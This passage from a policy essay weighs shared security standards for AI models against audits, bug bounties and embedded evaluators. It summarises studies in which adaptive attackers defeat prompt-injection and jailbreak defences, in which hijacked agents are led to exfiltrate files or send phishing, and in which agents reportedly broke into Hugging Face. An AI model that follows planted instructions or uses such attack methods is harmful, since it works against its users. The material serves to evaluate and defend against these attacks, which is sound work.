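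Advocates of binding rules think companies won't keep to minimum standards they set themselves. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, asserts that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that "no external standard stood in the way". ARI is campaigning for a federal law, and its complaint covers safety commitments in general. If ARI is right, though, the gap between the best and worst models could widen again at any time.

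Publishing a ranking also shows attackers which model to choose. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, but the ranking is public, so the benefit depends on the lower-ranked developers improving before many attackers use it. Success would mean that the easiest attack across all available models, including open-weight ones, takes more effort, not just that the average attack does.

### Sharing attacks between developers

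A jailbreak found in one model often works on others. If ten developers would each need 100 hours to find it, sharing the first discovery saves the other nine up to 900 hours in total and protects their models during the time they would have spent searching. This improves security only if the attack transfers between models and the other developers can defend against it before attackers use the same information.

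The last condition is easy to meet for attacks that are already public. FAR.AI reports that some of its successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find in about fifteen minutes of searching. Including these in a standard test gives criminals little help, and developers can no longer say they didn't know about them. For newly discovered attacks, a confidential channel is safer. When AISI tests models for developers, it uses such a channel to tell them about weaknesses in their safeguards and pass on the best defences it knows. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

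A common standard makes it easier for developers to exchange attacks. When everyone classifies attacks the same way, as MLCommons has tried to do since version 0.7, a developer can tell whether a new report describes a new weakness or a familiar one in different words. Developers could still exchange attacks without a standard. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information sharing second for importance, while neither red-teaming specifications nor technical standards made the top ten on that measure.

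Sharing conflicts with the need to keep tests secret. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, told NIST in response to a December 2023 request for comments that red teaming works only if developers don't know the testers' methods. Otherwise developers may, even unconsciously, build a model that passes the test but still has the underlying risk. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also argues for withholding details of jailbreaks because criminals could use them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian proposal that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but keep such sensitive material private.

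Testers can ease the conflict by giving some of their attacks to developers, who use them to build defences, and keeping the rest to check whether those defences work on attacks the developers haven't seen. Testers replace the private attacks as they become known. This costs more than a single fixed test, and someone has to keep finding new attacks.

Researchers could record when an attack first succeeds on one company's model and how long it continues to work on other companies' models. If pooling works, that time should be shorter for attacks in the shared pool than for similar attacks outside it.

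### Rewards from purchasers, insurers and regulators

Large institutions can reward security even when ordinary customers don't. FAR.AI wants governments to use its Minimal Standard in procurement and in deciding where to spend limited testing budgets. MLCommons expects regulators to use standardised measures when they write rules. A government can refuse to buy from a supplier that falls short, and losing a whole contract is a bigger threat to a supplier than having to accept a slightly lower price. A government can also consider harm to people who never bought the product, which private customers have little reason to do.

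An insurer would encourage security through its prices. Suppose that a breach costs a company $1 million, and that the yearly chance of a breach is 4% with an assistant that fails a test and 2% with an assistant that passes. The expected yearly loss is then $40,000 with the first assistant and $20,000 with the second, so the insurer could charge up to $20,000 less for the safer one. With the full discount, a company would save money by spending $15,000 a year on better defences. But the insurer must first know the two probabilities, and it can learn them only from the claims records of customers with both kinds of assistant, which no benchmark supplies.

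Supporters and sceptics disagree about how such requirements affect small companies. Apollo Research argues that clear standards help them compete on equal terms and spare developers the cost of rebuilding products when regulation arrives later. RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could shut small firms out. Both can be right, since a small company benefits from knowing the rules but suffers if compliance is expensive. Apollo sells evaluations, so it stands to gain if more buyers demand them.

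If this mechanism worked, purchasers would write measured limits into their contracts, some bidders would fail to meet them and repair their products before bidding again, and an independent tester would find the repaired products harder to break. A contract that requires only a certificate would be much weaker evidence, as would an insurance discount given to every customer who fills in a form.

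### Measuring successive versions

The red-team study of Claude models found that a model's resistance can fall from one version to the next, so developers have reason to repeat the same test on every release. NAAIMES advises evaluators to design procedures whose results can be compared across models, versions and dates. It says the scoring should always stay the same, but the prompts and settings may have to change if the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly.

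Security needs a separate test for each of the two aims. Repeating the old attacks word for word shows whether a defence that used to work has broken, but not whether the new version is secure, because an attacker would adapt to it. A second test, in which testers look for the best attack on each version, comes closer to showing this, but its results are harder to compare because they depend on the testers' skill. When a benchmark changes, its makers also need to run the old and new editions side by side for a while, or the scores won't be comparable, as happened with MLCommons' successive editions.

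Detecting a small decline in a system's security takes many tests. If an attack's success rate doubles from 2% to 4%, testers need about 1,100 independent attempts on each version of the system for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many tests is cheap with automated benchmarks but generally not with human red teams.

The network's document excludes safeguard testing and red teaming, so its members have agreed on how to make tests of models' capabilities comparable, but not yet tests of their resistance to attack. The clearest sign that comparable tests improve security would be a developer delaying a release because a repeated test showed that the model had become less resistant to attack, then restoring that resistance before customers receive the model.

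### What failing a minimum standard proves

Failing FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is meant to be conclusive evidence that a model is not secure. A secure model would withstand well-known attacks for which defences exist, so a model that doesn't withstand them is not secure, no matter how many other attacks the test leaves out. Passing doesn't guarantee security, because a model can withstand every attack on the list and still be vulnerable to others.

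Suppose that 20 of 100 models are secure, and that a test passes all 20 but catches only half of the 80 insecure ones. Every model that fails is insecure, but so are 40 of the 60 that pass. Passing therefore raises the chance that a model is secure from 20% to 33%, which is some evidence of security but far too little to justify a certificate.

The first premise can be false in practice. FAR.AI's graders don't check accuracy, so a model that knows nothing useful about weapons could fail the evaluation by confidently giving wrong instructions, which pose little danger. Random grading errors matter less, because the graders produce few false positives and a few would not make an attack count as universal.

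Correctly finding that a model fails the minimum standard doesn't establish that the developer will fix it, that the fix will stop other attacks, or that the standard is high enough to prevent serious harm. FAR.AI calls poor security "a choice, not a limit of technology", but if the best safeguards took their developers over a year, a competitor that starts today can't choose to have them next month. If models that fail the test also turn out to be easier to break with attacks it doesn't contain, that would show the standard is useful.

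### Best practice first, formal standards later

The UK government favours building up to standards gradually. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, proposes working with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It says it is acting now because AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and because some risks now appear while a model is still in development.

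Ministers have not ruled out compulsion. On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promising to "legislate wherever necessary".

The gradual approach is attractive because test methods change every few months, and a formal standard could tie testing to today's attacks. AISI's director had already warned in March 2025 against expecting mature standards while developers were preparing far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). Best practice is enough for some of the mechanisms above, since developers can share attacks and test every release without being required to.

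Voluntary guidance fits the weakest-model argument poorly, because the developers who most need to improve can ignore it. AISI's model testing has the same limitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model and relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. A voluntary scheme can therefore make participating companies more secure without improving the model that is easiest to attack.

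## The case that fixed standards invite checklist compliance, and the alternatives its holders prefer

Sceptics doubt that adopting a shared standard makes a company more secure. They expect checklist compliance, in which a company meets the written requirements without a matching gain in security. Customers may then trust the product more than they should, so a standard could do harm even if the product doesn't change.

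### The charge of security theatre

Much of this argument goes back to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, in which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming was becoming "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. They examined six public red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers.

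Every exercise turned up harmful or risky behaviour, yet none led to a decision to withhold the model. Specific examples of what the testers found were published for only half of the exercises. Developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the problems were fixed. Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as reassurance without saying what it found or fixed.

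The evidence from Feffer and colleagues supports the case against standards less than it first appears to. All six exercises took place before 2024, when testers had no agreed definition of red teaming, no rules for reporting results and no procedure for following up. Feffer and colleagues wanted public guidelines to fill those gaps. They also observed that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

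Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further and argue that no amount of testing can support the guarantees that policymakers want. They borrow an argument about ordinary software, where a program with just 30 yes-or-no branches can have more than a billion paths through it. Testers can check only a sample of those paths, so they must assume something about errors on the rest. Language models accept far more varied input. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that red teaming has helped to make developers' safety claims acceptable without making them dependable. Their argument is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but it applies to every kind of testing, including the kinds that critics of fixed standards prefer.

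People who want more standards also worry about checklist compliance. Gekker and colleagues warn that compliance "risks becoming a box-checking exercise" unless assessors test real security outcomes. Three of the authors work for a testing firm, and two of those three own shares in it. A fourth co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. Their warning suits businesses that sell something more demanding than box-checking. RAND showed independent reviewers the authors' disclosures and asked them to look for bias from these interests.

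The box-checking worry combines four arguments, which depend on different facts.

### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. Suppose a benchmark contains 200 jailbreaks and 80 of them work on a model, an attack success rate of 40%. The developer then trains a filter to recognise those 200 prompts, and the rate falls to zero. An attacker who rewords the prompts may still succeed 40% of the time, so the benchmark no longer gives a fair estimate of the danger from such attacks.

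Developers will optimize for a test instead of for security only if they know enough about the test to aim at it, gain something from a better score, and find it easier to raise the score than to improve security. How often they do this is an empirical question, but the argument is also limited in principle, because some test items are themselves the danger. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard covers jailbreaks that anyone can find online, so a developer who blocks them has removed attacks that an unskilled criminal would try first. Goodhart's law becomes a problem when the items represent a much larger set of attacks, as they do in MLCommons' benchmark.

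Testers can make it harder for developers to tune a model to a test by hiding the test items. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in the material to check later whether a model had trained on it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in private benchmarks. Secrecy keeps a model from memorising the answers, but its developer can still tune it to the general style of a test it has faced before.

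### A shared blind spot

Developers who all rely on the same test will all miss the weaknesses it misses. Suppose five developers check their models for a particular flaw and fix it if they find it. Assume that each test has a 30% chance of missing the flaw and that, if the developers use five different tests, the misses are independent.

| | Five different tests | One common test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
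| Chance that all five models keep the flaw | 0.2% | 30% | Under 0.1% |
| Chance that at least one model keeps it | 83% | 30% | 25% |

The common test makes it far more likely that one attack will work on every model. This matters most for prompt injection, where a single malicious email could succeed against every company's assistant and customers couldn't avoid it by switching suppliers. But the common test also makes it less likely that an attacker who tries several models will find a vulnerable one. The blind-spot argument therefore conflicts with FAR.AI's argument about the weakest model, and which one matters more depends on the attack.

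The last column shows that a common test creates a serious blind spot only if developers drop their own tests to make room for it. If they keep both, they do better on both counts.

The absence of a standard does not guarantee variety either. Researchers chose their own topics for the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, yet 69 of the papers dealt only with outputs whose harm people dispute, such as hate speech or violent images. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data and insecure code.

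*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect the rest of what red teaming should cover. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) explains that Microsoft's red team imitates real attacks on complete systems to try to overcome the limits of model benchmarks.

### Effort taken from security work

An engineer who spends a week assembling documents for an assessor can't spend that week fixing a faulty permission. Compliance reduces security in this way only if the company's security budget doesn't grow to cover the added work and that work prevents fewer attacks than the work it displaces.

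Both conditions are more likely to hold in a small company. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $500 million, but 15% to 30% of the security budget for a start-up whose budget is $2 million. Large developers are short of people more than money, because few specialists understand both AI systems and how attackers break them.

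Some compliance work is also security work. A company learns something about its product when it plants hidden instructions in 100 emails to satisfy an assessor, but not when it writes a policy nobody reads. A formal requirement may also help a security team get a larger budget. The checklist argument has the least evidence, for or against, of the four. Gekker and colleagues list "compliance fatigue" among the effects they want researchers to study.

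### Standards that arrive before the science

Brundage and colleagues point out that standards traditionally change over years while AI capabilities change within months. A standard that arrives too early can oblige everyone to keep using a poor method after researchers find a better one. For example, if a regulator had written MLCommons' draft benchmark into law, companies would have had to improve their scores on an evaluator that its makers considered too inaccurate for a finished test.

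The argument holds only if the method has serious faults and people cannot replace it quickly, usually because laws, contracts or certificates refer to it. Frequent new versions avoid this problem, but they make scores harder to compare over time and cost more to follow, so they can divert still more effort from security work. Waiting also has a drawback, because developers keep releasing products in the meantime.

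Some parts of security are ready for firm rules. Gekker and colleagues think new tools could soon verify who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and detect badly configured infrastructure. They expect other tools to need research breakthroughs that may take years, and they see reliable checks on a model's internal behaviour as one of the harder problems. Some of what the international measurement network has agreed on is basic. According to AISI, one point of agreement is that evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they start. A standard-setter who accepts the premature-standard argument could therefore fix the rules for access and configuration now and leave tests of model behaviour open to revision.

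### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues would rely more on an auditor's judgement than on a fixed test. Their audits would cover a whole company, including its internal use of AI, and would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on the scope, the auditor's access and the level of assurance they want.
2. The auditor records the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results.
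3. The auditor attacks the systems, reads internal documents and interviews staff, widening the inquiry if something unexpected turns up.
4. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor decides the conclusions.
5. The board receives the full report, and the public receives a summary with the scope, level of assurance and findings.
6. If the system changes in an important way, the auditor flags or downgrades the result until a new review.

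The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much trust an audit's conclusion deserves. They do not grade the company, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's security is terrible.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
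| AAL-2, moderate | Months | More of the system's workings, sample logs, incident records and staff | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware itself, with surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

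Suppose a company claims to screen every email before its office assistant reads it. At AAL-1, the auditor would test the version the company supplied and largely take the company's word about the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor would also verify that customers use the same version and look for evidence that staff follow the stated policy.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged that the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

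When auditors choose their own methods, a company cannot prepare for one known test, and different auditors are less likely to share a blind spot. But this approach costs more than a benchmark, and it lets companies shop for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that rigid standards lead to box-ticking and loose ones to this "opinion shopping". They propose financial disclosures, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their credentials. They want such a body partly because certifiers in other industries have failed.

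Illinois will test part of this idea. A state law signed in July 2026 will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Whether these audits could themselves become checklists will depend largely on whether auditors must attack the systems and examine how staff work, or only read the company's documents.

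### Flaw reports and bug bounties

Even a good audit relies on a small team with limited time. Longpre wants to draw on everyone else who might notice a flaw, including users, journalists, doctors and speakers of languages that a developer's own testers don't know. He says people who find a flaw now usually keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media, which alerts attackers as well as developers.

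Under his proposal, the finder would fill in a standard form with the details others need to reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. A coordinating system would send the report to every affected company, and each would investigate and reduce the risk. Cohen and Sherrets add in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that a central hub could collect the reports and analyse them for patterns.

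Outsiders also need legal protection, known as a "safe harbor". Many companies' terms of service forbid techniques that researchers use to find flaws, such as reverse engineering. Longpre notes that researchers who report conventional software bugs generally have this protection for major products, while those who report other kinds of AI flaws do not.

A bug bounty adds payment for researchers who report flaws. The company publishes which products people may attack and what it will pay, a researcher submits a flaw with instructions for reproducing it, and the company or a hired platform checks the report. If the flaw is genuine and new, the company pays the researcher and fixes the flaw. Google paid $12 million in one year to people who found problems in its software, according to Longpre. HackerOne, where Cohen and Sherrets work, runs bounty programmes as a business and has supported one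 for Anthropic, so it would gain from their wider use.

The size of the reward affects which flaws people look for. If a researcher needs 40 hours for a 5% chance of finding a flaw worth $10,000, the expected pay is $12.50 an hour. Skilled people will look elsewhere, and others will look for flaws they can find quickly. Feffer and colleagues saw this happen in red teaming, where testers with little time returned to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce.

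Flaw reports are less prone to Goodhart's law, since developers cannot know what outside testers will try next. They also bring in more varied testers than any single standard could. But they give customers no sound way to compare products. A product with 50 reports may be less secure than one with five, or it may have more people testing it. A report can also lead to a narrow fix that blocks one wording of an attack but leaves the underlying weakness in place.

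### Access is not yet evidence

In September 2026, several leading developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testers usually received a model shortly before its public release, too late to catch problems that arose earlier in development. Apollo, which is preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, gives the example of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, someone who helped establish the US government's AI safety effort in 2023 takes a similar view and regrets that the effort's evaluation team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the laboratories.

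OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged.

Even full access would not be enough, an objection stated in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The article addresses how to make the results of such access useful. Customers who read that evaluators spent three months inside a company learn nothing about whether its assistant resists attack.

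Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, ask what is being claimed, what the testers tested, and whether the two match. These questions help to separate an evaluator's access from the evidence the evaluator gathers. Suppose a company claims that its assistant resists prompt injection, and an embedded evaluator sends the assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions in plain English. If every attack fails, the result supports a claim about plain-English emails, but it is little evidence about instructions inside images or attached files, however much access the evaluator had. The evaluator must also be free to publish a bad result, because a company that can suppress failures will produce a record of successes whether or not its product is secure.

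### What the alternatives would still standardise

All of these proposals need shared rules. Assurance levels are useful to a customer only if auditors mean the same thing by AAL-2. A flaw-reporting system needs a common form, and a bounty programme needs a definition of a new flaw, or researchers could claim a separate reward for each rewording of the same jailbreak. Feffer and colleagues want every red-teaming report to include the resources the team used, whether it met its goals, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests the system had undergone.

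Outside evaluators' access also needs to be defined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose conditions would bar developers from owning their evaluators or making payment depend on the findings.

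These rules are also open to checklist compliance. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1, the forum's own standard for independent evaluators. He argues that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If he is right, an evaluator could pass that check while hoping to be hired by the company under review.

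The dispute is therefore partly about what to standardise. Critics prefer common rules for reporting, access and independence, which leave testers free to choose their attacks. A requirement to publish the number of attempts and the outcome of each finding gives developers no list of prompts to block. But it also sets no minimum, so a company could accurately report that its product is easy to break and keep selling it. Such a product would fail under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, but developers might do only enough to pass.

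## Whether standard tests measure what attackers can do

A developer who does just enough to pass a test makes a product safer only against attacks like those in the test. Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can watch what fails and try something else. Supporters and critics of shared standards disagree about how much this matters, and most of the evidence concerns prompt injection.

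### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

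Three of the twelve defences change the prompt, for instance by repeating the user's request after the outside text to keep the model following it. Three train the model on examples of attacks, four add a separate detector that screens text for attacks, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attackers were mostly programs that proposed an attack, scored the response and used the best attempts to write new ones. More than 500 people also attempted attacks in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

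The table gives results for seven of the defences on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an AI agent encounters planted instructions while doing jobs such as managing files or booking travel. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.

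| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
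| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive attack broke the undefended model in three-quarters of scenarios. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results would wrongly conclude that the model needed no protection.

The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompt defence against jailbreaks, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two defences that rely on training. Data Sentinel uses a hidden check, but attackers still got the model to do a different task from the one its user had set, and it did that task about as well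 as an undefended model would.

These are close to worst-case results. Nasr and colleagues gave their programs plenty of computing power, and the programs attacking detectors could see the detector's confidence score. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Even so, successful searches typically needed fewer than 100 queries in all but one of the sixteen pairings in the table.

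Even an automated adaptive test can understate the danger. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while the people as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people because many of them worked on each scenario and the program had only one run. But a public-facing company also has many potential attackers, and only one of them needs to succeed.

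### The US agent-hijacking test

The US government's AI testing centre at NIST, later named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found a similar gap in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and much better than its predecessor.

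Red teamers from CAISI and the UK's AISI wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and measured them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The high rate therefore isn't the result of attacks that work only on the tasks used to develop them.

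The model is now old, so the 81% figure doesn't show how secure current products are, and the result is more useful as evidence about tests. The model did improve on the previous Claude, but only against attacks that already existed. Evaluators using a standard based on those attacks would have certified it as one of the safest models available.

CAISI also found that AgentDojo left out some serious kinds of harm. Its staff added tasks in which an attacker tried to make the agent run an untrusted program, send out all of a user's cloud files or email personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was meeting that day. The agent often did so. The staff also spent several days fixing bugs and improving the software, which suggests that a widely used test needs maintenance even if attackers' methods don't change.

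### Later attacks, and defences that held

By late 2026, fixed attacks had largely stopped working on the strongest models, and attacks written by people were becoming less effective too. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public red-teaming competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A buyer could conclude from this that prompt injection was nearly solved.

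Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built an attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts, and tested it on 100 invented scenarios. Every model became easier to break as the attacker became more capable. Even the most robust models sometimes followed planted instructions when tested against the strongest versions of the attacker.

The attackers' goals in this study were harmless, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutoring session to record someone's vital signs. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure a model's ability to ignore planted instructions separately from its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse a harmful one, so the results probably overstate how often an attacker could do damage directly. They still matter for security because an attacker could combine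 innocent-looking steps into a harmful action.

Smaller studies have found similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. That figure overstates the average because the researchers deliberately chose vulnerable cases, 40 per model.

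Some defences held against adaptive attackers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences on five models with an adaptive attacker that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. On GPT-4o mini, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacker got through four of these five, but not Progent, which restricts what an agent may do with its tools. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups that had to protect secrets from an adaptive attacker. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application's code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

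Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences because their attack would have failed against it in most scenarios. With these defences, the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside material, so planted text can't add new actions. For example, if an office assistant has decided to fetch three emails and summarise them, nothing in those emails can make it send a message.

These successful defences limit what the system can do when the model is fooled, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises. A fixed test is less misleading for such a defence, because rewording an instruction doesn't give the agent a permission it lacks. But the restrictions also limit the legitimate work an assistant can do. One that settles its plan in advance can't handle a request such as "do whatever the client's email asks". Detectors can also make an assistant less useful. PIGuard,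 the strongest defence in the table above, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A standard therefore needs to measure usefulness as well as attack success, because an assistant that did nothing would get the best score if only attack success counted.

### Why success rates from different tests often can't be compared

Attacks against PIGuard succeeded 0% of the time when the attacks were fixed, 28% in Ma and colleagues' test and 71% in the table above. All three figures may be correct, because the tests used different models and scenarios, and the attackers had different information and numbers of tries.

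Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with an analogy from medicine. Comparing the two-year survival rate of patients on a new drug with the three-year survival rate of other patients wouldn't show whether the drug works, even in a larger trial, because the two rates measure different things. An attack success rate likewise estimates an underlying quantity, such as the chance that one try at a harmful request succeeds. Two attack success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its own quantity accurately.

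Published research often fails the first condition. One well-known paper reported an 89% success rate for its new jailbreak and 31% for an older method, and concluded that the new one was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had one. In their own experiment, they sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 without any jailbreak. When they asked each one 50 times at a setting that made the answers more random, they got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a published comparison had scored 88% on the same model with about as many tries. The graders weren't identical, but simply repeating the requests seems to have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

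The second condition fails when the test items are poor. Each of those 160 requests was meant to break an AI company's rules, but one asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests on political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model would lose marks for answering the two acceptable requests.

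Weaknesses like these are common in language-model benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

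The review covered tests of reasoning, coding and much else, so it doesn't show how good security benchmarks are in particular. It also required judgement, and two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. Security tests have the added difficulty that attackers, unlike arithmetic problems, change in response to the model.

### One try or many

The number of tries can change a result more than the defence does. By the formula for repeated independent tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K, an attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in ten tries with probability

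1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

Two laboratories could report 5% and 40% for the same product if the first counts each try as a test and the second counts ten tries as one test, which succeeds if any try does. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker who sends a planted email to each of a company's 100 employees gets about 100 tries.

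The same formula explains why a test in which every attack fails still leaves room for risk. After 1,000 independent failures, the highest plausible success rate is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

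Repeated attack attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI repeated attacks on five tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%. But the attacks worked most of the time on some tasks and seldom on others. If half the attacks always worked and half never did, repeating them would not raise the average success rate.

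An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, since later tries are more likely to succeed. The formula can therefore show that two scores aren't comparable, but testers shouldn't use it to convert between them. They would do better to report the success rate for each task after one, ten and 100 tries. Reporting each task separately would also distinguish serious attacks from minor ones. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and an average gives them all the same weight.

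In the human competition, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models protected by MELON. MELON therefore looks strong if the measure is the share of attempts that succeed, but it failed if the measure is whether anyone eventually gets through, because competitors beat every challenge that Nasr and colleagues set.

### Errors by automated graders

A grader can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both systems. Let α be the true success rate. If the grader catches a share TPR of the successful attacks and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failed ones, the rate it reports will on average be

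reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on two systems and the grader correctly judges 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the grader catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a reported attack success rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a reported rate of 60%. The second system looks much less secure only because the grader makes different errors on it.

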